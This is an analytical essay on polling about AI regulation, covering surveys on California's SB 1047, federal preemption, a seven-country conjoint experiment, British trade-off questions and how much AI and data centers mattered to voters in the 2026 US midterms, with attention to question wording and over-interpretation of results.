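AIPI's July question presented both sides, but its summary of the opponents' case included the charge that supporters were "fear mongering", which may have made the opponents sound unreasonable. After critics attacked its earlier polls, the institute wrote a new question with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher skeptical of regulating AI. The new question replaced that charge with a more serious argument, that the bill would harm the open-source AI needed for competition and safety research. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% support for the bill, within the 59% to 70% that the institute had found on its own, so the earlier wording had apparently not created the majority.

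The same poll shows that this support was not very firm. When voters read longer arguments and chose which side they agreed with, the bill's supporters led by 54% to 28%. When voters also read who was on each side, the lead narrowed, to 48% against 33%. Agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50% among Democrats but barely changed among Republicans (46% and 47%). The named critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, and the named supporters included Elon Musk. The arguments changed too, so the poll can't separate their effect from that of the names, but Democrats may well have taken a cue from Pelosi.

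Sponsors of the bill reported the highest support. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor, commissioned a poll in May 2024 that found 77% in favor. This appears to be the poll David Binder Research conducted among 800 likely voters. Another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, released *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), which reports a survey of voters across the country. The release does not give the question, so readers can't tell whether those voters had seen any argument against the bill.

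### The AI Policy Institute's survey of June 2026

AIPI says its mission is to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and it wants politicians to regulate AI more aggressively. Its advocacy is a reason to check its questions, but its results are still worth considering. It publishes its full question wording and crosstabs, which many sponsors don't.

The June 2026 survey centers on three forced choices. Voters preferred mandatory "guardrails" for advanced models to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on building more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The ban was temporary, as in AIPI's January 2025 poll. The answers consistently rank guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last, which random answers would be unlikely to do.

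The institute's report on the survey states that the central questions included the counterargument to regulation. That is true only if the rival option counts as the counterargument. The description of guardrails mentions preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, but no cost, delay or loss of competitiveness. Respondents worried about those drawbacks would have had to think of them unprompted.

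Other questions in the survey did include opponents' arguments. AIPI asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and in six of them voters read an argument against it or for a lighter approach.

| Policy | Opponents' case stated? | For more oversight | For less or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails, not no regulation | No | 78% | 8% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | Yes | 71% | 13% |
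| Government focus on safety review, not on AI opportunity | Yes | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, not light-touch oversight | Yes | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, not voluntary review | No | 65% | 22% |
| Formal safety review before release | Yes | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards, not company-led ones | Yes | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | Yes | 59% | 23% |

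Across the six questions that gave the opponents' case, an average of 66% of respondents supported oversight and 20% opposed it. These figures summarize the survey better than 78% and 8%. Opposition is more than twice as high, but still less than a third of support.

Support across those six ranged from 59% to 71%, even though the policies are so alike. Voters were 12 points more likely to back a bill that required testing than an arrangement in which the government was "working with" companies to test their models. The more likely explanation is that many of them wanted safety checks in general and were not comparing the details of each plan. They may instead have preferred companies to run the tests themselves, as the bill would have them do, but the same voters wanted the government, not companies, to set safety standards and check compliance.

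AIPI's method section mentions split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample see different wordings, but the crosstabs show about 1,007 people answering each of questions 15 to 29, including three of the eight above. If the same people answered all the versions in the published order, they read about bioweapons and cyberattacks several times before reaching the testing bill. Some may also have repeated their earlier answers to seem consistent, so the eight results are not independent tests.

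A comparison over time avoids some of these problems. The January 2025 poll offered almost the same choice between the ban and no regulation. Support for the ban rose from 48% in that poll to 63% in June 2026, while support for no regulation hardly changed, so the ban probably gained mostly from people who had been undecided. The guardrails option is harder to compare because the June 2026 wording no longer required a government board to certify models. The option's lead over the ban grew from 38 points to 45, possibly because it had become less strict.

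An advocacy group can also influence how readers understand accurate numbers. One chart in AIPI's report is headed "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but it leaves out several surveyed measures with less Republican support, including required review (62%), government-led standards (61%) and shared standards with other countries (49%). The report also concludes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans "accept" a local data center if it comes with AI guardrails. Those voters were choosing between a data center with guardrails and one without. When they could choose to have no data center, only 44% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans picked the one with guardrails.

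Sponsors on the other side can write questions that mention drawbacks only for regulation. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked registered voters to choose between "limited government regulation" and strict regulations "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Limited regulation got 43%, strict regulation got 33%, and 23% weren't sure. This is one of the few recent polls in which the stricter option loses, and that result required both a warning about China and the lack of a middle option.

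### Polls on a single national standard

Polls from different sponsors have also conflicted on whether a federal AI law should replace state laws. TechNet and Demand Progress polled voters within days of each other in November 2025, while Congress was debating whether to block state AI laws.

| Poll | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | A single national development policy | 71% |
| | 50 states each mandating their own policies | 29% |
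| Demand Progress | A federal minimum, with states free to add more | 53% |
| | A single national standard, with states barred from adding to it | 34% |
| | Not sure | 13% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | States may regulate until Congress passes a law | 50% |
| | States may set their own rules | 20% |
| | States may not regulate AI | 16% |
| | Not sure | 14% |

TechNet's question left out the most popular answer in the Demand Progress poll, a federal minimum that states can exceed. It also had no option for people who were unsure, and it didn't mention that a single national policy might cancel laws already protecting the respondent. The two results are still compatible, because many people probably like the idea of a national standard but don't want their own state stopped from going further.

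Demand Progress's poll has its own weaknesses. Only 1,529 of its 2,257 respondents were still taking part by this question, and people who stay to the end of a political survey may have stronger views than those who leave. Those still answering had also just been asked three questions about Republican efforts to put a ban on state AI laws into a military funding bill. But earlier in the survey, when nearly everyone was still taking part, 52% wanted states to be free to make AI laws and 35% did not. The result hardly changed, so neither problem seems to have affected the answers much.

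The answers to AIPI's question can support opposite headlines. AIPI adds the 50% who would let states regulate until Congress acts to the 20% who would let states set their own rules, and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. An industry group could add the same 50% to the 16% who would bar states entirely, and report that 66% would end state regulation once Congress passes a law. The question didn't establish what the 50% want to happen to state laws after Congress acts.

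Press releases can distort results further. TechNet wrote in its summary that 68% of voters think state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI, but those voters had agreed with a statement about "national security standards". Demand Progress announced that 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the ban on state AI laws. According to its toplines, the group asked that question only of people who had identified as Democrats, so the figure can't represent independents in general.

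Advocates also choose which polls to collect. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) lists dozens of surveys from universities, news outlets and campaign groups, but leaves out TechNet's and Napolitan's. A reader relying on it would see no polls with results that favored the industry.

### Results that survive a balanced question

Majorities still favor mandatory safety rules when the question is balanced, meaning that it describes what a policy would do, gives each side a serious argument and lets people say they don't know. The poll that AIPI wrote with Ball found this, as did a survey of 1,202 adults that the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland ran in July and August 2025. Respondents to the Maryland survey were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both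 parties still favored all five proposals for regulating AI within the United States. Balanced questions mostly don't produce support in the 80s, because levels that high tend to come from questions that mention no drawback.

People agree less on who should write and enforce the rules. In AIPI's July 2024 survey, 74% of Californians supported safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities, but only 53% supported the new state division that would have overseen them, and 34% weren't sure. Support for a goal may therefore overstate support for the agency needed to achieve it.

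The best evidence that voters have a real opinion about AI comes from a pair of questions in the Demand Progress poll, where many Republicans who normally distrust regulation seemed to make an exception for AI. On regulation of business in general, 61% of Republicans worried more that the government would do too much and 25% that it would do too little. On AI, 62% worried more that it would do too little and 24% that it would do too much. The published toplines list the more popular answer among Republicans first both times, so some respondents may have just picked the first option. But Democrats chose the second answer on business by 65% to 27%, so most people were evidently reading the options.

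## What do people choose when safety and innovation conflict, and does it differ by country?

In a survey experiment that made people choose between AI rules meant to protect them and AI rules meant to promote innovation, most choices in the United States, Britain and Germany favored safety. In China and India, choices split almost evenly. These results come from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The survey company Dynata ran the experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in those five countries, Brazil and South Africa.

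### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policy packages whose features vary at random, and researchers use those choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg gave each package three features, each with two possible values.

| Feature | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the regulation | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
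| Who develops it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it applies | National level | International level |

These features make eight possible packages. A computer drew two different ones and showed them side by side. The respondent picked one, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Everyone did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, respondents read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

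If someone chooses national safety rules written by technology firms over international innovation rules written by governments, that choice alone can't show whether they wanted safety, trusted technology firms, or preferred national rules. But across the experiment's 128,151 comparisons, safety appeared about equally often with every combination of the other features, so if people chose packages with safety more often, safety must be the reason.

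The usual measure is the **marginal mean**, the share of packages with a given feature that respondents chose, averaged over the packages' other features. Respondents always chose one of two packages, so a marginal mean of 50% means the feature made no difference on average.

This method avoids several problems with direct questions. Respondents don't agree or disagree with a statement, so a habit of agreeing can't inflate the result. They did tend to pick the first package, choosing it 55.8% of the time. That could move the result of a fixed-order poll by several points, but here it cancels out because safety came first as often as innovation did. Asking people to choose also removes differences in how they use rating scales. Chinese respondents rated every kind of package higher than people elsewhere did, which would have distorted a comparison of approval ratings.

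In the conjoint experiment, 39% of the respondents failed a demanding attention check, a long question about news sources with an instruction partway through to select only radio and TikTok. Choices made at random pull every marginal mean toward 50%, so they can weaken a result but can't create one. The preferences were slightly stronger among respondents who passed the check.

Randomization can't correct for how the features were worded. "People's safety against AI harms" mentions people and a danger to them, but "technological innovation in AI" doesn't say who would benefit. The introductory texts partly made up for this by describing gains such as productivity and economic growth, but a package offering faster medical discoveries might have been chosen more often than one offering innovation.

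### What a 12-point gap means

Respondents chose about 56% of the packages meant to strengthen safety and 44% of those meant to strengthen innovation. This 12-point gap (12.5 before rounding) looks small beside the majorities in ordinary polls partly because it includes comparisons in which both packages had the same purpose. When both were meant to strengthen safety, respondents had to pick one, so they chose exactly half of those packages however much they cared about safety.

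To find out what happened when the purposes differed, those ties have to come out. If the computer had drawn the two packages independently, half the comparisons would have tied on purpose. But it never showed two identical packages. Each package could face seven others, of which three had the same purpose and four had the other one, so 3/7 of comparisons (43%) tied. If p is the share of choices that went to safety when the purposes differed, then:

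marginal mean for safety = (3/7 × 0.5) + (4/7 × p)

A marginal mean of 0.5625 gives p = 0.61, meaning respondents chose the safety package about 61% of the time when the other package was for innovation.

The 61% is a share of choices, so the experiment shows that people lean toward safety on average but can't show how many of them do. Everyone might lean slightly toward safety, or 22% of people might always choose it while the other 78% choose without regard to it. Both would produce the same marginal mean.

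The other two features mattered much less. Packages from governments beat packages from technology firms by 2.9 points, and international packages beat national ones by the same amount. The lead for governments depended on the order of the questions. It works out at about half a point in the first set of comparisons people saw, and it was 3 to 4 points larger in later sets. Safety already led by about 12 points in the first set.

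The experiment is strong evidence that people want safety to come first, but weak evidence that they want the state to impose binding rules. Its introduction described packages from technology firms as "private self-regulation". Yet according to the published estimates, a national safety package from technology firms would win about 53% of its comparisons, and an international innovation package from governments about 47%. Respondents cared about the purpose of the rules, and only slightly about whether a government or the industry wrote them.

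Safety's lead was similar in all three areas, at 12 points in the workplace and policing and 14 in warfare. Governments had no clear lead over firms in the workplace but led by 5 points in policing and 3 in warfare. The experiment didn't cover the dangers that frontier AI laws are mainly about, such as help with biological weapons. People would probably put safety first there too, since they did so in three quite different settings.

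### Seven countries compared

The first column of figures below shows average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The third shows the result of the calculation above for each country. The other columns show gaps between marginal means, in percentage points, and a minus sign means that respondents preferred the opposite.

| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Choices for safety when purposes differed | Governments over firms | International over national |
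|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.5 | 22.2 | 69% | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| US | 5.4 | 16.8 | 65% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14.2 | 62% | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9.3 | 58% | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 4.8 | 3.0 | 53% | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 5.6 | 1.3 | 51% | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The Chinese result has a p-value of 0.072, which means that if Chinese respondents had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. Researchers usually call a result significant only if that figure is below 5 in 100. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the preference for safety in India as "more modest", but they acknowledge in their supplement that it also falls just short of significance. In both countries the preference is significant in the unweighted data.

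The result for India is less certain than the one for China. In China, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from just below zero to 2.7 points, so any preference for safety is probably small. In India, it runs from just below zero to about 6 points. Dynata reached few Indians with little schooling and had to weight them heavily, some by a factor of 17. By a standard approximation (1 plus the square of the weights' standard deviation), the design effect for India is 6.7, so the 2,060 Indian interviews were about as informative as 300 from a simple random sample. Indians were also the most likely to fail the attention check (53%), so careless answers may be hiding a stronger preference. That explanation is less plausible for China, where 31% failed.

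China also had the highest agreement that AI requires regulation, but Chinese respondents were almost as happy with rules meant to build up the industry as with rules meant for safety. Support for regulation doesn't necessarily mean that people want to restrain AI, so pollsters who compare countries should also ask what the regulation is for.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people care more about growth in countries that have large AI sectors and are at earlier stages of development. This fits China and India. It fits Brazil and South Africa less well, because they lean much more toward safety even though the World Bank puts them in the same income group as China. People's views of AI may explain more. Respondents who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly, and Chinese respondents were the most optimistic about AI. Seven countries are too few to test either explanation properly.

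American respondents leaned toward safety nearly as much as Germans, who live under the European Union's AI Act, and far more than Chinese respondents. The results don't support the claim that Americans want to put innovation first to keep up with China. They are also awkward for US policymakers, because Lundgren and Tallberg say that the US approach roughly combines innovation, self-regulation and national rules, which was the least popular of the eight packages. That description fits the federal government better than states such as California, which have passed their own AI laws.

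Germany is the only EU member in the experiment, so the results provide little evidence about the rest of the union. In an older survey, from June 2023, the polling company FORSA interviewed 1,506 people in Germany by telephone for the German government, using randomly selected numbers. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed the answers and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment, whereas left-right ideology made little difference to the choices in the seven-country experiment. One reason may be that Cremaschi and colleagues sorted people by the party they planned to vote for, while Lundgren and Tallberg used views on economic questions such as public ownership, and someone can follow a party's line on AI without sharing its economic views.

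### A weaker preference among elites

Safety's lead over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among respondents with advanced education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among those with none of the three. The better-off group was also 8.6 points more supportive of government authority. Legislators tend to come from this group and to know other people in it, so if this is right, they may underestimate how much the public wants safety to come first.

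This comparison calls for caution because Lundgren and Tallberg didn't plan it before they collected the data, so it is more likely to be a fluke than their main results. It also pools all seven countries, whose samples differ greatly in income. In India, 48% of respondents counted as high-income, as did 35% in China, compared with about 13% in the US, Britain and Germany. The elite group may therefore include many people from India and China, and its weaker preference for safety may partly reflect where its members live.

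### Britain's six trade-offs

*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports on a second survey, which tested specific conflicts in one country. Diffusion, a research organization that Stone directs, ran the survey with funding from the Minderoo Foundation. YouGov interviewed 2,911 British adults between November 27 and December 19, 2025, and the weighted results are based on 2,774 of them. Respondents read six pairs of statements and chose the statement in each pair that was closer to their own view.

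| Subject | Protective statement | Permissive statement | Protective | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Government should be able to investigate, audit and, if necessary, halt risky AI systems | Britain should trust leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily, so bureaucracy doesn't slow innovation | 78% | 10% |
| Copyright | AI companies should need creators' permission and pay them | Access to the material keeps the UK competitive | 70% | 17% |
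| US technology | Relying on American companies makes the UK too dependent | American tools keep the UK at the cutting edge | 69% | 15% |
| Children | Restrict or even ban AI tools for children and teenagers | Let them use AI to prepare for a digital world | 67% | 23% |
| Digital identity | No national digital ID, because it would help officials and companies track people | Make it easier to prove identity online | 51% | 35% |
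| Health records | Don't share records with private companies, even anonymized | Share anonymized data to develop treatments and improve care | 48% | 41% |

Stone writes in the summary that the public chose safety over economic opportunity in all six questions. That is a loose use of "safety", because only the question on oversight is about the safety of AI systems in general. The others are about creators' pay, national independence, childhood and privacy, and the statements on digital identity don't mention AI.

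The six results all point the same way, but the differences between them are more useful. On oversight, 10% chose the permissive statement, which promised faster innovation and less bureaucracy. On health records, 41% chose the permissive statement, which promised new treatments and better care. The protective statements also differed, so the promised benefit can't fully explain the gap. But the pattern suggests that people give up innovation much more easily when it is abstract than when it means medical treatment. Opponents of safety rules would do better to talk about delayed drugs than about competitiveness.

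The result on oversight also differs greatly from that of the British part of the seven-country experiment, which Dynata ran at about the same time. When one package came from a government and the other from technology firms, Britons chose the government's only about 55% of the time, partly because many people were choosing by the rules' purpose instead. Yet if every Briton had put safety first and favoured governments only to break ties, they would still have chosen the government's package in 75% of those comparisons. The wording probably explains much of the rest. Stone's question asked about a power to stop "risky" systems and offered trust in companies as the alternative, while the experiment asked who would develop the rules. People may want a government that can stop a dangerous product without much wanting it to write the rules. In the same British survey, 80% said they had little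 or no trust in the government's ability to control AI.

Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the web version of the report, sorts respondents by their pattern of answers into six "mindsets".

| Mindset | Share of adults | Concerned about AI's future | Have used AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% |
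| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% |

Even the Market Optimists, the only group in which most people are excited about AI, overwhelmingly support stronger government powers, according to Diffusion. So the majority for oversight isn't limited to people who fear AI. But as in the American polls, it may include people who would prefer a general ban on AI, which none of the six pairs offered. Diffusion suggests that the Alarmed Populists could switch from supporting regulation to supporting a ban if they never see any protection.

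### Choices that cost nothing

Neither survey specified how much innovation people would lose by choosing safety, so the results don't show how much they would sacrifice for it. Respondents in the seven-country experiment don't seem to have seen the two as opposites. They rated even the pro-innovation packages above the midpoint of the scale on average, and safety raised a package's rating by only 0.2 points out of 7. Most people apparently liked both kinds of rules and liked safety rules somewhat more.

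Researchers could measure how much people would sacrifice for safety by adding a drawback to the packages, such as a delay of zero, one or five years before hospitals get a new diagnostic tool. If safety packages kept winning with a one-year delay but lost with a five-year delay, the researchers would know roughly how much delay people would accept. Lundgren and Tallberg kept to three features so that respondents could compare the packages easily, which is reasonable but leaves the size of the sacrifice unknown.

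People readily put safety first when the downside is vague. Stone cites a September 2025 poll in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 89% of UK adults wanted safety to take priority over speed even if this slowed AI development. Slower development affects an industry, so it's much easier to accept than a longer wait for your own treatment or a factory that opens in another country.

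Survey respondents don't have to live with the trade-offs they choose, however precisely the survey describes them. If a real safety law led to job losses or delayed medicines, the people affected would know it and might complain loudly, while the people it saved from an accident would probably never find out. Support could therefore fall after a law took effect, even if the earlier survey answers were sincere. It could also rise after a serious AI accident, which would make the danger less hypothetical. Lundgren and Tallberg point to nuclear power, where public opinion on regulation has reacted strongly to major events.

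## How much does AI matter to people when they vote?

In the congressional elections of November 2026, 23% of voters told the CNN Voter Poll that AI and data centers were crucial to their vote, and another 33% called them a major factor. The total of 56% is large for such a new issue, but about 90% of voters called the cost of living crucial or a major factor, and about 90% said the same of government corruption. There is little evidence that many people changed their vote because of AI.

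### Asking for the most important issue

The strictest measure of salience is an open-ended question. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. Respondents see no list, so anyone who answers "AI" thought of it unprompted. But the question only records what comes to mind first, so AI would score close to zero even if it were everyone's fifth-biggest concern. Sorting the answers also requires judgment, since a parent's complaint that computers are taking her children's jobs could be counted under technology or unemployment.

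Other pollsters ask people for their single top issue in an election. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 28% of likely voters named threats to democracy, 27% the economy, 16% immigration and 13% health care. That left 16% for everything else, so few voters can have put AI first. These answers can also change quickly. Since June, the share naming democracy had risen by 10 points and the share naming the economy had fallen by 11. Many voters probably still cared about both issues and changed which one they put first.

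A poll that asks voters to choose their top concern from a list can measure concern about AI only if AI is on the list. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reported early CNN exit poll results in which 39% of voters chose the economy as their top concern, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. Those figures add up to 100%, so AI was apparently not an option. Voters who cared most about AI would have had to pick something else, and the results can't show whether there were any.

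### Ranking AI against 38 other issues

*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation from the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues in importance and reports that it rose more than any other issue over the previous year. The presentation does not include the ranking's date or the question asked. Its other surveys ran from December 2025 to March 2026, so the ranking probably reflects voters' views early in the election year.

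A rank doesn't show how far apart the issues are. AI might have been almost level with the issue in 20th place, or a long way behind the one in 28th. The rank also depends on how the pollster divides up the list. If gas, groceries and rent are listed separately, a single concern about prices can take three places above AI. The finding that AI rose fastest is harder to dismiss, because an unchanged list distorts both years in the same way. But an issue that starts near the bottom has more room to rise.

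Blue Rose's presentation also contains an example of how naming AI in a question can inflate concern. In March 2026, 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job for any reason in that time. The second question covers everything in the first, so its figure should be at least as high.

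### Asking about candidates

Some pollsters ask directly whether a candidate's position on AI would affect people's votes. In a Quinnipiac University poll released about five weeks before the election, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Like the AI Policy Institute's question about politicians' quotes, this question covers only AI, but party outweighs almost everything else when people actually vote. In November, 92% of Republicans and people who lean Republican voted for the Republican House candidate, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

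A better test would be a conjoint experiment that uses candidates instead of policy packages, because it could compare the effect of a candidate's AI policy with the effect of the candidate's party.

Existing experiments come close to this but concern jobs, not safety testing. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Borwein and colleagues, which found that candidates' promises to protect workers were less effective when the threat to jobs came from automation and AI than when it came from other economic shocks, such as offshoring.

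Blue Rose reports a stronger effect. It combined survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos, run between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. This is consistent with AI's low rank. A promise about AI may be new to voters, who have heard politicians argue about prices for years.

But the example in the presentation doesn't mention testing or disclosure. It predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a guaranteed new job, protected income of up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. People may have responded to the offer of health care rather than to the warning about AI. The result is some evidence that AI can help a candidate who offers economic protection, but almost no evidence that supporting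 safety rules for frontier AI helps a candidate.

### The exit poll of November 2026

The CNN Voter Poll asked people to rate issues one at a time, which allows higher ratings than other methods because a voter can call every issue crucial. The comparison with other issues is therefore more informative than the 56% itself, and AI and data centers came well behind the cost of living and corruption.

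CNN's figures come from a poll that the research company SSRS conducted for a consortium including the major television networks and the Associated Press, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*. SSRS interviews people at polling places and in the weeks before the election, and later adjusts the results to match the actual vote, as Edwards-Levy (2025) explained in *CNN exit polls find voters in key races dissatisfied with Trump*. Figures published on election night can therefore shift by a few points.

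The consortium's members share these interviews, so their results can't confirm one another. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters considered AI data centers a major factor, which matches CNN's 56% but adds no new evidence. In 2024 the Associated Press had a separate survey, AP VoteCast, that might have served as a check. For 2026 it published The AP Voter Poll, a survey of more than 100,000 voters described in WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). The AP was a member of the consortium, so this poll also drew on SSRS's work.

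A bigger problem is that the question combines two issues. CNN describes the item as "AI and data centers", while CBS describes it as "AI data centers". If CBS's phrase is closer to what voters saw, many of them may have been rating only data centers.

People object to data centers mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI safety. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), in an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 28% mentioned environmental harm when explaining their opposition, 15% mentioned their quality of life and 10% mentioned utility bills. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. Some voters who called the item crucial were probably thinking about their water supply and had no view on testing frontier models. The 23% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share who considered AI itself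 crucial.

### Eight points of the Democratic margin

Voters who called AI and data centers crucial backed Democrats over Republicans by 66% to 31%. They were 23% of the electorate, so they contributed 0.23 × (66 − 31), or about 8 percentage points, to the Democratic lead.

Democrats led the House vote by about 10 points, 54% to 44%, based on combining ABC News's separate figures for men and women. If 8 of those points came from people who called AI and data centers crucial, everyone else favored Democrats by only about 3 points. A campaigner could easily conclude from this that AI had decided the election.

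The trouble is that the same calculation works for any group that leans Democratic, whatever its reasons.

| Group | Share of voters | Democratic | Republican | Contribution to Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called AI and data centers crucial | 23% | 66% | 31% | 8 points |
| Women | 53% | 58% | 40% | 10 points |
| Voters under 45 | 30% | 64% | 32% | 10 points |
| College graduates | 47% | 62% | 36% | 12 points |
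| People with no religion | 26% | 77% | 21% | 15 points |

These contributions add up to 55 points, more than five times the actual lead, because the groups overlap. A 30-year-old woman with a degree, no religion and strong feelings about AI counts in every row. The contribution of people with no religion is larger than the whole Democratic lead, but that doesn't mean their lack of religion decided the election.

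Whether AI won votes depends on how these people would have voted if AI had not been an issue. Most of them may have been Democrats who would have voted the same way anyway. ABC News groups voters by party and counts those who lean toward a party as part of it. Democrats were 48% of the electorate and voted 97 to 2 for Democratic candidates, Republicans were 44% and voted 92 to 6 for Republican ones, and independents were 8% and favored Democrats by 55 to 33.

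If 30% of Democrats, 16% of Republicans and 23% of independents called AI and data centers crucial, and all of them voted like the rest of their group, they would make up 23% of the electorate and split 66 to 32, almost exactly what CNN found. In that case, AI would not have changed any votes. A gap of that size between the parties is quite plausible, since Democrats were more worried about AI in most polls that year.

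It is also uncertain whether voters cared about the issue before they chose a candidate. Some voters choose a candidate first and then come to care about the issues that candidate talks about. Someone who had already decided to vote against President Trump's party might have heard a Democrat attack data centers, agreed, and later told a pollster that the issue was crucial.

The result also has explanations that don't involve AI. CBS News (2026) attributes the Democratic victory to anger about the economy and calls the election a referendum on Trump. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), based on the AP poll, describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by him.

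AI may still have affected how people voted. If one in twenty of the 23% of voters who called AI and data centers crucial switched from Republican to Democratic because of the issue, that would be 1.15% of the electorate. Each switch subtracts a vote from one party and adds one to the other, so the margin would move by 2.3 points, enough to decide a close race. The exit poll can't distinguish an effect of this size from no effect.

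### Voters near data centers

Comparing places gives better evidence that the issue moved votes. *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (Mother Jones, 2026) describes a YouGov/Economist survey in which the share of people planning to vote Democratic rose from 54% in May to 61% in October among those living within about a mile of a data center, and from 53% to 55% nationally. Trump's unpopularity and high prices affected the whole country, so they should account for a rise of about 2 points in both groups. Something local might explain the other 5 points near data centers.

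Chance might also explain the change, because few people live that close to a data center. If each survey had reached 200 of them, random variation alone could produce a change of almost 10 points. The two groups may also not be comparable. Developers started new projects between May and October, so some people who counted as neighbors in October did not in May.

The August survey in Talking Points Memo makes a stronger claim, that opposition to data centers may have helped Democrats win. Among opponents of local data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats when the analysis controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits.

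This rules out the simplest objection, that Democrats just happen to dislike data centers, but dislike of Trump could still explain the result. He campaigned loudly for data centers, and independents who disliked him may have turned against them for that reason. These voters would then appear in the data as opponents of data centers who vote Democratic, even if data centers had no influence on their vote.

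The same article reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centers and related construction. Those votes show what people want but not how much they would give up for it, because a voter could support a measure and still choose any candidate she liked.

### Messages that persuade without mobilizing

Battiston and colleagues tested whether politicians can get people to act by talking about AI. They surveyed 11,418 adults (3,979 in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy) between October 10 and November 4, 2024. Their paper, which the Berlin research institute RFBerlin published before peer review, is one of the few experiments that measure both people's opinions about AI policy and their willingness to act on them.

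The experiment randomly assigned respondents to one of four groups. A control group of 3,304 people read nothing. The other three groups each read a different three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by a fictional politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Respondents who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

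Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
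|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

Both the pessimistic and the balanced statements made people want more government action. The pessimistic one didn't make them more willing to sign anything, and the balanced one made them less willing. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue makes people less ready to mobilize, which would help explain why politicians had said so little about it.

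That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The pessimistic statement is the closest to what a campaigner for AI rules would say, and it did not reduce signing. Nearly all of the fall in signing after the balanced statement came from the optimistic petition, which fell by 3.4 points. The balanced statement therefore put people off campaigning for AI, but there is little sign that it put them off campaigning for protection from AI. The optimistic statement did reduce signing of the pessimistic petition by 2.3 points, which is unsurprising given its message that things would turn out well.

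Stated willingness to sign a petition is also a weak measure of action. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one, but about 3% did when the survey offered a link at the end. The researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects only on what people said they would do.

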